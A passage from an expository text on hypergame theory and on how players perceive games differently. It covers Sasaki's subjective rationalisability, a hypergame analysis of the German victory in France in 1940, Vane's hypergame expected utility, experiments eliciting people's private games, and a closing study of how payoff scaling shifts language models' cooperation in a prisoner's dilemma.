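Sasaki's alternative is subjective rationalisability, the endless chain of best responses defined in the previous section. Each link must be a best response in the game that the player attributes to whoever is choosing. An endless chain cannot be computed, but Sasaki proves that the analyst can stop at any viewpoint with inside common knowledge, where the player believes their own game is common knowledge. The analyst finds the rationalisable actions there, then works back up and keeps the actions at each layer that are a best response to something kept in the layer below. In the hunt, B thinks everyone sees B's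 table, where only hare is rationalisable. A knows this, so A's best response in the true table is also hare.

Sasaki's example shows how far the prediction can differ from the conventional one. The first table is player 1's private game, with player 1's payoff listed first in each cell. The second is the game that player 1 thinks player 2 sees and believes is common knowledge. The two games differ only in player 1's payoffs.

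| Player 1's private game | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| b | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Player 1's picture of player 2's game | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| b | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If nobody randomises, the second table has one Nash equilibrium, *c* with *z*. In the conventional analysis, player 1 therefore expects *z* and chooses *c*, for a payoff of 1. But *x* and *y* look more attractive to player 2 than *z*, and all three are rationalisable. Player 1's best response to *x* or *y* is *b*, and the best response to *z* is *c*, so both *b* and *c* are subjectively rationalisable.

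Sasaki then supposes that player 2 has in fact never thought of *c* or *z*, and sees a smaller game in which *y* is better than *x* whatever player 1 does, so player 2 chooses *y*. By player 1's own table, *b* now earns 3 and *c* earns nothing, so player 1 would have done badly by following the conventional prediction. The prediction fails partly because it leaves out randomisation. If players can randomise, the second table also has an equilibrium in which each player chooses between their first two actions with equal probability, and player 1's best response to that is *b*.

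Subjective rationalisability often predicts very little. In a stag hunt that both players see correctly, stag and hare are both rationalisable for each hunter, so the concept rules out none of the four outcomes. Sasaki accepts this and defends the concept as an exact account of what a given hypergame implies. It is the best of the three rules for a single encounter in which at least one player has a view of how the others see the game. If it leaves several actions open, an analyst needs evidence about the players, such as what they did last time, to predict which they will choose.

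### The fall of France, 1940

In their 1979 hypergame study of the German victory in France in 1940, Bennett and Malcolm Dando compared what the two high commands thought was possible. The French expected Germany to attack either at the Maginot Line (the fortifications along the border with Germany) or further north through Belgium, and they could reinforce one or the other. Trencsenyi presents the study in tables that rank the outcomes for each side, with Germany's rank first. A higher number is better, and whatever is good for one side is equally bad for the other.

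| French private game | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

In this game Germany does better in the north whatever France does, and France's best response is to reinforce the north, so those two choices are the only Nash equilibrium. Brumley reports that Bennett and Dando found no fault with the French plan within this game, since it covered everything the French thought Germany could do.

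The German command saw that it could also attack through the Ardennes, the wooded hills between the two fronts, and that France could counter-attack there.

| German private game | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
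| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both sides had seen this larger table, in equilibrium Germany would have attacked in the north and France would have chosen the Ardennes counter-attack. Letting the players randomise doesn't help explain what happened, because Germany still attacks in the north every time. The Ardennes attack is Germany's best response only if France reinforces the north.

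Suppose that France had the small table and Germany had the large one, but Germany assumed that France had the large one too. Germany would have attacked in the north and France would have reinforced the north, which is the battle the French had prepared for. France's failure to see the Ardennes option therefore doesn't explain the attack by itself. Germany also had to expect France to reinforce the north, and the obvious reason to expect that was knowing that France had the small table. With that knowledge, Germany would attack through the Ardennes and get its best outcome, which is France's worst.

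Trencsenyi reached a similar conclusion with a program that searches for private games in which an observed outcome makes sense. The search had to use weak equilibrium because the actual outcome has no cell in the French table. With the rankings and the French game held fixed, only one German game qualified, in which France could only reinforce the north. That is an odd way to describe Germany's belief about what France would do. Subjective rationalisability is a more natural description, because under it Germany can keep the large table and attribute the small one to France.

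Germany didn't need to be certain about French plans, either. A moderately confident guess could have been enough. If the ranks are treated as payoffs, attacking through the Ardennes is better than attacking in the north whenever the chance of France reinforcing the north is above one in three. A German command that had no idea what to expect, and so considered the three French options equally likely, would have been indifferent between the two attacks. The exact threshold means little, because different payoffs with the same ranking would change it.

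A competing explanation doesn't need a hypergame. Suppose both sides saw the large table and France was certain that Germany would attack in the north. Reinforcing the north is then a best response, tied with the counter-attack option, so the real outcome is rationalisable in an ordinary shared game. France would have needed complete certainty, though. The counter-attack option is as good as reinforcing the north against an attack in the north or on the Maginot Line, and much better against one through the Ardennes, so any chance of an Ardennes attack would have made it the better choice.

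The tie between the two French options is doubtful, because forces committed to the Ardennes would probably have handled a northern attack less well than forces already in the north. If the cell for that outcome were one rank worse for France (4 for Germany and 1 for France), the large table would have no equilibrium without randomisation. In the equilibrium with randomisation, Germany attacks through the Ardennes a quarter of the time even though France knows about every option, so the attack could happen without any misperception.

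#### What the historical record adds

Military historians' accounts support part of the story. *The Fall of France*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the French as ahead of the Germans, or nearly so, in almost every category of military power. This makes a mistaken view of the German plan a more plausible cause of the French defeat than simple weakness. The French expected any attack to come through Belgium, and they gave the approaches from the Ardennes the lowest defensive priority because they regarded the forest as "impenetrable".

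The French command had considered the Ardennes and dismissed it, so the small table, which omits that route, overstates their ignorance. A more accurate French table would include the third German option and rank it very low for Germany. Reinforcing the north would still be the equilibrium choice, so the prediction doesn't change. But this table describes the French mistake as a wrong estimate of how that option would turn out rather than a missing option, and somebody could have checked that estimate.

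The University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a review of May's history of the campaign, reports his view that the Allies' major error was to misunderstand Germany's political and military intentions. This view also places the fault in the Allies' beliefs, but more in their beliefs about what Germany would do than about what it could do. It is therefore closer to the competing explanation, in which France knew Germany's options but was wrongly certain which one Germany would choose.

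German planners first put the main weight of their attack in the north and moved it to the Ardennes only in early 1940. The first plan matches the equilibrium of the large table, and the second matches the best response to France heading north. Under the model, we would expect this change if the Germans became surer of French plans in between, but showing that they did requires separate evidence.

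Bennett and Dando also knew how the campaign had ended, as analysts of any past conflict do, so their tables need support from evidence other than the outcome. Trencsenyi's search needs it even more, because the outcome is one of its inputs. *Trying Not to Lose It*, a study of Allied strategy in 1940, points to *Servir*, the memoirs of the French commander Maurice Gamelin, which contain orders, instructions and letters from the time, as well as a postwar analysis of his decisions. The wartime documents can help establish the French private game. The postwar analysis is much weaker evidence, because Gamelin was defending his decisions and knew the outcome.

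Given these rankings, the tables show that a French blind spot alone would not have led a rational German command to choose the Ardennes. They don't prove why France fell, but they give a historian reason to look for evidence of what the Germans expected France to do.

In the hypergame of the 1944 Normandy landings that Brumley summarises, both sides knew that the Allies could land at Normandy or Calais and that the Germans could defend either. The Allies deliberately let the Germans learn that they were buying maps of the Calais region, which encouraged the Germans to believe that Normandy was a feint. In the German private game, the equilibrium was an invasion at Calais against a defended Calais. The Allies had a good idea of what was in that game because they had encouraged the belief behind it.

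### When you suspect that an opponent sees less

A player who only suspects how the opponent sees the game faces a harder choice. Acting on the suspicion can bring a large gain if the suspicion is right, but doing so makes the player predictable and leaves them exposed if it is wrong. The equilibrium strategy of the full game is safe, but it gains nothing from the opponent's mistake.

Russell Vane, who developed the hypergame normal form, proposed a measure for weighing the two. As Vane (2005), in *Planning for Terrorist-Caused Emergencies*, defines it, the hypergame expected utility of option *i* is

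HEU*ᵢ* = (1 − *g*) × EV*ᵢ* + *g* × WC*ᵢ*

EV*ᵢ* is the option's expected value, given the player's beliefs about the opponent. WC*ᵢ* is its value in the worst case. The weight *g* runs from 0 to 1 and represents uncertainty, or what Kovach and colleagues call the fear of being outguessed. At *g* = 0 the player trusts their beliefs completely, and at *g* = 1 they compare options by worst case alone. Vane includes the worst case because a planner's probabilities come from incomplete knowledge, so a plan optimal for those probabilities is likely to be brittle and easy for an opponent to outthink.

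The rock-paper-scissors case from the previous section shows how the measure works. Under the player's beliefs, the opponent would show rock with probability 0.415, paper with probability 0.420 and scissors with probability 0.165, rounded to three decimal places.

| Player's choice | Expected value | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | −0.254 | −1 |
| Paper | 0.249 | −1 |
| Scissors | 0.005 | −1 |
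| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so its expected value is 0.415 − 0.165, or about 0.25 of a point per round. In the worst case, the opponent anticipates paper and shows scissors, and the player loses a point. If *g* is the player's estimate of the chance of being outguessed, paper's hypergame expected utility is 0.249(1 − *g*) − *g*. Equal mixing is worth 0 whatever the opponent does, so paper is better only while *g* is below 0.249/1.249, or about 0.2. A player who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of being outguessed should therefore mix equally.

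In the general pattern Kovach and colleagues describe, responding directly to the believed behaviour is best when fear is low, and the equilibrium of the full game is best when fear is high. For a short stretch in between, the equilibrium of the smaller game that the opponent is thought to be playing does better than both. Here, that equilibrium is to show paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. It beats both paper and equal mixing only when *g* is between about 0.196 and 0.201, and by less than a hundredth of a point, so the practical choice is between paper and equal mixing.

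The result depends more on what the player assumes about the opponent than on small changes in fear. Under the previous section's correction, an opponent who has never heard of scissors always shows paper. Scissors then has an expected value of about 0.50 and stays better than mixing until *g* reaches about 0.34. The player should therefore work out what a person with the suspected view would do before estimating *g*.

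Vane doesn't give a way to measure *g*, and instead plots each option's value over the whole range. This is sensible, because it is hard to say whether one's fear of being outguessed is 0.15 or 0.18, but much easier to say whether it is above or below a half. For the German command of 1940, if the ranks again stand in for payoffs and its best guess was that France would reinforce the north, the Ardennes attack beats the northern one until *g* reaches two-thirds. The command could therefore have doubted its guess a good deal and still preferred the Ardennes, whereas a little doubt is enough to make playing paper a worse choice.

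Vane also adjusts the weight for how a plan might fail. If a plan can succeed in several ways, the weight falls from *g* to *g*², so moderate uncertainty counts for less. If everything has to go right, the weight rises to 1 − (1 − *g*)². At *g* = 0.2, these weights are 0.04 and 0.36. The curves are rough and not based on data, but the distinction is useful because two plans with the same expected value and the same worst case can still differ in how easily the worst case happens.

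A fixed *g* is also appropriate only for a single decision. Over many rounds, an opponent who repeatedly sees scissors played will learn that the move exists, so the player's chance of being outguessed rises each time the player plays it.

### Seeing the wrong game, or thinking too few steps ahead

Players can also make poor predictions about one another even when they all see the game correctly. In the standard example, a guessing game, many players each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random, averaging about 50, should guess 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess 22, and so on down to 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

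Level-k models describe people by how far they follow this sequence. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, and a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, many first guesses fell near 50, 33 and 22. Guessing 0 is usually a mistake in such a group. If half the players guess 33 and half 22, the target is between 18 and 19, so the players who guessed 22 win.

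The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer and colleagues published in 2004, changes one assumption, so that each player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels rather than all being one level below. A level-2 player who thinks 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1 expects an average of 40, so guesses about 27 instead of 22.

These players all understand the rules, the range and the prize correctly, and differ only in what they expect the others to do. A hypergame would therefore contain the same private game for everyone, and its equilibrium would wrongly predict that everyone guesses 0. Trencsenyi and colleagues identify a complementary weakness in level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, which recognise that people reason differently but offer limited insight into why. If the reason is that some people think they are playing a different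 game, these models cannot represent it.

Levels of reasoning and levels of hypergame are easy to confuse because they share a word. A level-2 player in the guessing game takes two steps of reasoning inside one game, while a level-2 hypergame contains beliefs about other people's versions of the game. B could reason ten steps deep in the misread stag hunt and still hunt hare, because hare is the best choice in B's table at every step. A level-1 hunter with the true table would hunt stag if they expected the other hunter to choose at random.

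Someone who guesses 50 may not have thought about the other players at all, or may have misread the rules and be aiming for the average itself. An experimenter can separate these causes by announcing that all the other guesses come from a computer that picks numbers at random. Anyone who understands the target should then guess about 33, however many steps of reasoning they normally take, while someone who thinks the target is the average will still guess 50. With only two players, the lower guess always wins, so failing to see that 0 can't lose is also a mistake about the game.

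The distinction also affects what would have helped the French command. If its error was to stop thinking too soon, it should have asked what the Germans would do once they expected France to go north. But if it believed that tanks couldn't get through the Ardennes, that question would have led back to the same plan, and it needed to send someone to test the roads instead.

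## Finding out which game people believe they are playing

The right advice for the French command in 1940 depended on what it believed, which historians can study only through its papers and decisions. Researchers who study living people can also ask them to describe the game by drawing, ranking or rating its outcomes. Or they can watch what people choose and infer the private games in which those choices make sense. Asking gives more detail, but the answers depend on the form of the question. Inferring doesn't require people's cooperation, but many private games usually fit the same choices.

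Devetag and Warglien point out that experimenters long simply assumed that subjects were playing the intended game. In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer listed "What game do people think they are playing?" among the top ten open questions in the field.

### Rebuilding games from squares

Devetag and Warglien first asked which games people can represent correctly at all. In their first experiment, 70 students in Venice and Trento saw 16 squares that varied in size and shade of grey on a screen. They had to pick four that obeyed two orders at once, one for size and one for shade. Each pair of orders had the same structure as the two players' preferences in a well-known game.

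The four games were a coordination game, a game of pure conflict, the prisoner's dilemma, and chicken. Players rank the outcomes the same way in a coordination game and in opposite ways in a game of pure conflict. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Each would most like to drive on while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves.

In the second experiment, 68 students in Trento had two minutes to rebuild each of the same four games. This time they knew that shade stood for their own payoff and size for the other player's, and that they would play the games afterwards. The second column below lists the other player's ranks, ordered from your best outcome to your worst (4 is the other player's best).

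| Game | Other player's ranks | Correct in first experiment | Correct in second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 94% | 87% |
| Pure conflict | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 77% | 78% |
| Chicken | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 66% | 66% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 44% | 51% |

You can see why the lower rows are harder by writing the four outcomes in a line from your best to your worst, then drawing three arcs that connect them in the other player's order, from their best to their worst. In the coordination game and in pure conflict, every arc joins neighbouring outcomes. In chicken, one long arc passes over the other two without crossing them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of the arcs cross.

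Devetag and Warglien took this distinction from linguistics, where the arcs link words that depend on one another. In almost all sentences in natural languages, the arcs don't cross. Arcs that don't cross fit inside one another like brackets, so a person can deal with one pair at a time. When arcs cross, the person has to keep all the outcomes and both orders in mind at once.

The prisoner's dilemma can be described briefly, though, as pure conflict with the middle two outcomes swapped. Someone who forgets only the swap is left with pure conflict, which was the answer in 20 of the 39 errors in the first experiment. Another 15 were the coordination order, which takes more than one mistake to reach, so forgetting the swap can't explain all of the errors.

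If the difficulty lies in holding the orders in mind, people with better short-term memories should do better. To test this, Devetag and Warglien had 38 of the Trento students repeat strings of digits. Students who could repeat longer strings rebuilt more games correctly, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). It appeared in pure conflict and chicken but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where those who failed could repeat 5.8 digits on average and those who succeeded 6.0. Devetag and Warglien suggest that the prisoner's dilemma is so hard that even people with good memories fail. But 19 of the 38 got it right, so they differed from the rest in some way that the digit test didn't measure.

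#### What people did with the wrong game

In the second experiment, 23 students got chicken wrong and 33 got the prisoner's dilemma wrong. Devetag and Warglien analyse 17 and 23 of these errors, respectively. The rest may belong to students who ran out of time, for whom the program filled in a game arbitrarily. Of the 23 wrong prisoner's dilemmas, nine were games of pure conflict and five were coordination games. A student could have produced 23 different wrong orders, so if the errors had been spread evenly across them, we would expect about two in those categories instead of 14. The errors in chicken simplified the game less often. Six of the 17 were coordination games, but nine were about as complex as chicken itself. The finding that people simplify therefore rests mostly on the prisoner's dilemma, and on few people.

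The students then played each game against a random opponent, with their own version of it on the screen. Their pay depended on the true game, and they received no feedback. Of the 17 students who had built chicken incorrectly, 15 chose a best response in the game they had built, as did 20 of the 23 who had built the prisoner's dilemma incorrectly.

The true game predicts the second group's choices less well. Defecting is the best response in a prisoner's dilemma, but only 15 of the 23 defected. The other eight appeared to cooperate, but seven of them were choosing the dominant or equilibrium action in their own version of the game. Of the 35 students who built the game correctly, about a third, or roughly 11, cooperated. An observer who attributed all the cooperation to goodwill would therefore have misjudged about seven of the 19 cooperators.

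These students could see their private game while they chose, and 21 of the 23 wrong prisoner's dilemmas contained a dominant action, which makes the best choice easy to find. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people follow a simple private game when it is in front of them, but weaker evidence about views they hold only in their heads.

### Asking which game a conflict resembles

Copying a game from instructions is also different from deciding which game describes a quarrel with a colleague. In 2012 Halevy, Chou and Murnighan asked people to represent conflicts as payoff matrices. Each of two players can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible matrices. More than 70 per cent of people produced one of the same four games, as Halevy discussed in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013).

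Two assumptions are enough to produce exactly these four. The first is that people believe both sides face the same choice. The second is that they believe they are better off with a cooperative opponent than with a competitive one, whatever they do themselves. The only open questions are then which outcome is best and which is worst.

| | Worst: I cooperate alone | Worst: we both compete |
| --- | --- | --- |
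| Best: we both cooperate | Stag hunt (Halevy's "assurance") | Maximizing difference |
| Best: I compete alone | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |

In the maximizing difference game, cooperating is better for a player whatever the other player does, and the only reason to compete is to finish ahead.

*Mental Models at Work* (Halevy, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) put these two questions to 413 adults in an online questionnaire. Of these, 84 per cent said that their best outcome in a conflict comes when both sides cooperate, so at most 16 per cent could have had a prisoner's dilemma or chicken in mind. Answers about the worst outcome were split almost evenly. Those who chose mutual cooperation as best tended to share more when they divided an imaginary sum with a stranger.

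The 2012 studies also linked people's picture of a conflict to how far they cooperated in negotiations and whether they deceived the other side. In the later work, which included a 12-week diary study of working life, Halevy and colleagues found that beliefs about the best outcome were more closely tied to conflict and mistreatment at work than beliefs about the worst were. They also found that people revised their beliefs after conflicts, so a competitive view may partly result from bad treatment as well as cause it.

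A thousand employees, or a language model, can answer two questions quickly, but the answers can only distinguish between four games. The two hunters in the misread stag hunt would give different answers. A's best outcome is hunting stag together, while B, who thinks that a lone hare hunter gets 7, would most like to hunt hare alone. If B had thought that payoff was 5, the answers would not reveal the error. They also would not reveal a mistake that was only about the partner's payoffs, because both questions ask what is best or worst "for me".

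#### How much comes from the form

The figure of 70 per cent may be partly due to the matrix itself. In *Constructing Conflict Templates*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Steinmann (2026) had 268 people invent a conflict and evaluate its four outcomes for both sides. Some filled in a matrix, and others ranked outcomes they had described in sentences. Only 12.7 per cent of the results matched one of the four games rank for rank. Random answers would match 0.7 per cent of the time, so people do favour these games, but much less strongly than the earlier figure suggests.

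A looser test, which also accepted games with the same dominant actions and equilibria, raised the share to 50.7 per cent. Steinmann compares this with a chance rate of about 5 per cent, or 4 of the 78 strategically distinct games. That rate may be much too low, because a test that ignores the exact ranks compares little besides dominant actions and equilibria. In three-eighths of all strictly ranked matrices, either both players have a dominant action or there are two equilibria.

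People who filled in matrices had about twice the odds of producing a symmetric game as those who ranked sentences, and their games were more competitive. A matrix makes it easy to see whether the two sides mirror each other, so some of the symmetry probably comes from the format. Many people also struggled with the task. Of the 172 who received matrices, 85 gave two outcomes the same number despite being told not to. Of the 96 who wrote sentences, 38 described the two one-sided outcomes in identical words, so they could not rank one above the other.

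### Letting people name the options

Halevy's questions limit the options to cooperating and competing. Someone who sees a dispute as a choice between going to court and going to the newspapers has to translate those options into cooperating and competing before answering. Fischer, Avrashi and Givon (2024), in *Subjective game structures*, object that this kind of method covers only the alternatives researchers have already considered. They also doubt that untrained people can turn their hopes and fears into numbers.

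In their method, a person reads about a conflict, names two courses of action for each side, and lists what each side would experience under each of the four combinations. The person then picks a picture that matches how good or bad those experiences would be, such as a tree somewhere between bare and in full leaf, or a jar between empty and full. A separate group of 83 people had already rated the pictures, and the researchers use the average ratings to convert each pick into a payoff.

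Fischer and colleagues tested whether people build the same game twice. They gave 141 people invented conflicts, and 121 of them came back about a week later. The researchers scored how closely two games agreed in their dominant actions, equilibria and other strategic features, with a maximum score of 10. Pairs of random games scored about 5.3.

Games that one person built in a single sitting with two different sets of pictures scored between 8.6 and 9.3, so the choice of pictures hardly mattered. After a week, the average was still 8.4 for a trade agreement between two countries, but it was 5.3 for a dispute about ownership in a socialist community and 5.2, no better than chance, for a conflict over a drug cartel. A single interview about a conflict like the last two may record little more than the person's mood that day, and repeating the interview a week later is an easy way to check.

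#### The Israeli-Palestinian conflict

In a second paper with the same main title, *Subjective Game Structures* (2025), the same three researchers applied the method to a real conflict. Between March 2019 and February 2020 they questioned 141 Jewish Israelis recruited at a university and 86 Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank who were visiting Israel. Each person built one game with the trees and another with the jars.

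In 72 per cent of the games that Israeli participants described and 41 per cent of those that Palestinian participants described, one outcome was best for both sides, nearly always mutual cooperation. Almost nobody on either side described a prisoner's dilemma. Israeli participants predicted that Israel would choose the more cooperative of its two options in 81 per cent of cases, while Palestinian participants predicted this in 48 per cent.

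These percentages exclude many games. The researchers wanted to compare cooperation with confrontation, so judges removed games whose options weren't clearly one cooperative and one confrontational action. That left 134 of the 282 Israeli games and 150 of the 172 Palestinian ones, so the Israeli figures describe fewer than half of the Israelis questioned. The comparison leaves out people who saw the conflict as a different choice, such as one state or two, even though the method was meant to let them define the conflict for themselves.

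The Palestinians were also 12 years older on average, and neither group was a random sample of its population. The researchers add that the war that began in October 2023 has probably changed how both sides see the conflict.

Averaging hid much of the disagreement within each group. Mutual cooperation was best for both sides in the average Palestinian game, but in fewer than half of the individual Palestinian games. Palestinians who expected Israel to cooperate gave it payoffs that made cooperation attractive, while those who expected confrontation gave it payoffs that made confrontation attractive under almost any conditions. An analyst who put the average into a hypergame would model a player who resembles few of the people questioned.

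Without a record of the true game, the results can't show which group was mistaken.

The prisoner's dilemma was also rare in Steinmann's sample, at 3.7 per cent even under the looser test, and Devetag and Warglien's students found it the hardest game to rebuild. Few people seem to describe their own conflicts as prisoner's dilemmas unprompted, though it may be the best-known game in the field.

### Working backwards from choices

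Analysts can't question the dead, and people in the middle of a conflict have reasons to lie about it, so analysts have to work from the record of what people did. To find private games that fit the fall of France, Trencsenyi's program generates every candidate game and keeps those in which the observed choices form an equilibrium.

Trencsenyi also applied it to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which both players cooperated. Each candidate private game combines the player's own ranking of the outcomes with the ranking the player attributes to the other. Trencsenyi allows four rankings, each representing a social attitude.

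| Attitude | Ranking, best outcome first | Mutual cooperation above defecting alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interested | I defect alone, both cooperate, both defect, I cooperate alone | No |
| Altruistic | I cooperate alone, both cooperate, both defect, I defect alone | Yes |
| Hostile | I defect alone, both defect, both cooperate, I cooperate alone | No |
| Cooperative | Both cooperate, I defect alone, both defect, I cooperate alone | Yes |

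Four possible attitudes for oneself and four for the other player make 16 candidate private games. For mutual cooperation to be a Nash equilibrium, both attitudes must rank it above defecting alone. Two of the four attitudes do, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 private games. Either player could hold any of these, so 4 × 4 = 16 level-2 hypergames fit a single act of mutual cooperation. If each player assumes that the other shares their attitude, each has only two possible private games, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 level-1 hypergames.

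These numbers would be much larger if Trencsenyi had allowed more rankings. Of the 24 possible strict rankings, 12 place mutual cooperation above defecting alone. If all 12 were allowed, each player would have 144 possible private games, and there would be 20,736 pairs.

The equilibrium rule also affects the number of possible pairs of private games. Trencsenyi required a strong equilibrium here. The weak form would allow two more private games for each player, because an altruist cooperates even with someone they believe to be self-interested or hostile. This would raise the number of pairs from 16 to 36.

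The private games that haven't been ruled out also lead to different predictions for the next round. A player who attributes the cooperative ranking to both sides believes they are in a stag hunt and will defect if they come to doubt the other player, while an altruist will keep cooperating. After one round of mutual cooperation, an analyst can't tell which kind of player they are observing, so they can't predict whether that player will keep cooperating if trust breaks down.

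### Telling kindness from misreading

Trencsenyi traces each ranking to an attitude, but a mistake can produce the same ranking. Suppose one player knows that defecting alone pays 5 and mutual cooperation pays 3, but would rather have 3 each than take 5 and leave the other with nothing. A second player cares only about money and wrongly thinks that defecting alone pays 2. Both can have the cooperative ranking in the table and cooperate.

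Only the second player is mistaken. Payoffs express preferences and not just money, so the true game with the first player was never a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the second player the correct figure would probably end the cooperation, but repeating it to the first player would have no effect.

A player can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to the ranking. In the theory Fischer and colleagues use, people consider how likely the other player is to make the same choice as them. If that probability is *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating looks better whenever *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In standard theory, this reasoning is a mistake when the players choose separately, because cooperating doesn't make the other player cooperate. But someone who reasons this way can cooperate even if they read every payoff correctly and care only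 about their own.

Some choices are simply slips. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) tried to make good choices as easy as possible. They gave 100 people eight games with three actions for each player. Before choosing, each person ranked the possible pairs of payments and estimated how many of ten opponents would take each action. Both answers stayed on the screen while the person chose.

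Alempaki and colleagues found that only 54 per cent of choices were best responses when judged by people's own money, and 57 per cent when judged by their own rankings. Random choice would achieve a third. Among people whose rankings showed that they disliked unequal payments, switching from money to rankings raised the share from 54 to 61 per cent, so concern for others explains only a small part of the failures. Devetag and Warglien's students did much better, probably because they had only two actions to choose from and one was often obviously best.

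A program that treats every choice as part of an equilibrium will attribute each slip to a private game. A safer program would give each candidate game a probability and allow for mistakes. Alempaki and colleagues found that people made poor choices less often when those choices lost them more payoff, so an apparent mistake is better evidence of a different private game when the loss is large.

#### Questions and choices that separate the explanations

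A few more observations can distinguish these reasons for cooperating. The table shows what to expect from each kind of player in the prisoner's dilemma above. In the last column, the opponent is a computer that is certain to cooperate and whose winnings go to nobody.

| Why the player cooperated | What they say defecting alone pays | Which they prefer: 3 each, or 5 for them and 0 for the other | Choice against the computer |
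| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread the payoff as 2 | 2 | 5 and 0 | Cooperate |
| Cares about the other player | 5 | 3 each | Defect |
| Expects the other to choose alike | 5 | 5 and 0 | Defect |
| Made a slip | 5 | 5 and 0 | Usually defect |

The last two rows differ by only one word, but a second round with a new human partner would help tell them apart, because a slip is unlikely to happen twice. The question about preferences has to show the actual amounts, as Alempaki and colleagues' ranking task did. If it used the phrase "defecting alone" instead, a player who misread the payoff would answer from the wrong table and appear to care about the other player.

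Choices can also reveal how large an error is. Suppose a hunter in the stag hunt has a mechanical partner that hunts stag with a known probability *p*. If the hunter believes that hunting hare alone pays *h*, and is right about the rest of the table, stag seems the better choice when *p* is above 2/(8 − *h*). An experimenter who sees the hunter switch at one half, rather than at the correct 0.4, can work out that *h* is 4.

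That calculation depends on the assumption about the rest of the table. A hunter who correctly puts the lone hare payoff at 3, but thinks that two hare hunters get 3 each instead of 2, also switches at one half. The two hunters make the same choice at every value of *p*, so the experimenter can't tell from their choices which mistake either has made. Changing the game would help separate them. If the experimenter announces a bonus of 1 for hunting hare alone, the first hunter switches at 0.67 and the second at 0.60. But if their choices were as erratic as those in Alempaki and colleagues' experiment, it would take many rounds to detect so small a difference. The experimenter could find out immediately by asking each hunter what two hare hunters get.

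A direct question can also change the view it is meant to measure. Asking player 2 what happens when someone shows scissors reveals that scissors exists. So it is better to ask open questions first, such as who is involved and what each of them could do, and to ask about particular outcomes only after the person has chosen a move.

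## Testing which game a language model is playing

An interviewer who asks player 2 about scissors can't make player 2 forget the question. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can avoid this problem by starting each conversation with a copy of the model that has no memory of the others. They can ask one copy to describe a game, have another play it, and repeat both steps thousands of times. They can also describe the same game to many copies in different words and compare what they do.

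Most tests of how models interpret games work in this last way. If a researcher multiplies every payoff in the hunters' table by ten, a hunter should still choose stag whenever the partner's chance of choosing stag is above 0.4. Translating the rules or renaming the actions shouldn't change the choice either. If a model's play changes by more than chance would explain, the model is responding to something other than the game's structure.

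The test doesn't reveal why a model's play changes with the scale of the payoffs. A model that defects when the payoffs are tiny may have misread the small numbers, in which case it has a different private game. Or it may have read them correctly but followed a habit learned from its training text, such as treating small sums as unimportant. Passing the test also proves little, since a model that always picks the option called A would play the same way at every scale without using the payoffs at all.

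Some changes also preserve the game more reliably than others. Rescaling the payoffs preserves it as long as the player cares only about the payoffs. A translation preserves it only if it is accurate, and a story can add reasons for acting that the payoff table leaves out.

### Larger and smaller payoffs

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a prisoner's dilemma at ten different scales. Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each copy to keep its total penalty as low as possible. These were the basic penalties for the copy choosing the row:

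| | Other copy chooses A | Other copy chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Chooses B | 10 | 2 |

A brings a lower penalty whatever the other copy does, so choosing A is defecting and choosing B is cooperating. Han and colleagues multiplied the four penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They also wrote the prompt in five languages and added a line telling each copy that it was either cooperative or selfish. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 choices.

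| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

The highest of ten rates will always be above the lowest, even if the scale has no effect. To allow for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and checked how often a gap as large as the real one appeared. Such a gap appeared in about one in 400 shuffles for Claude and in none for the other four models.

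The gap averages only 15 points across the five models because they moved in different directions, so the average doesn't describe any one of them. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew.

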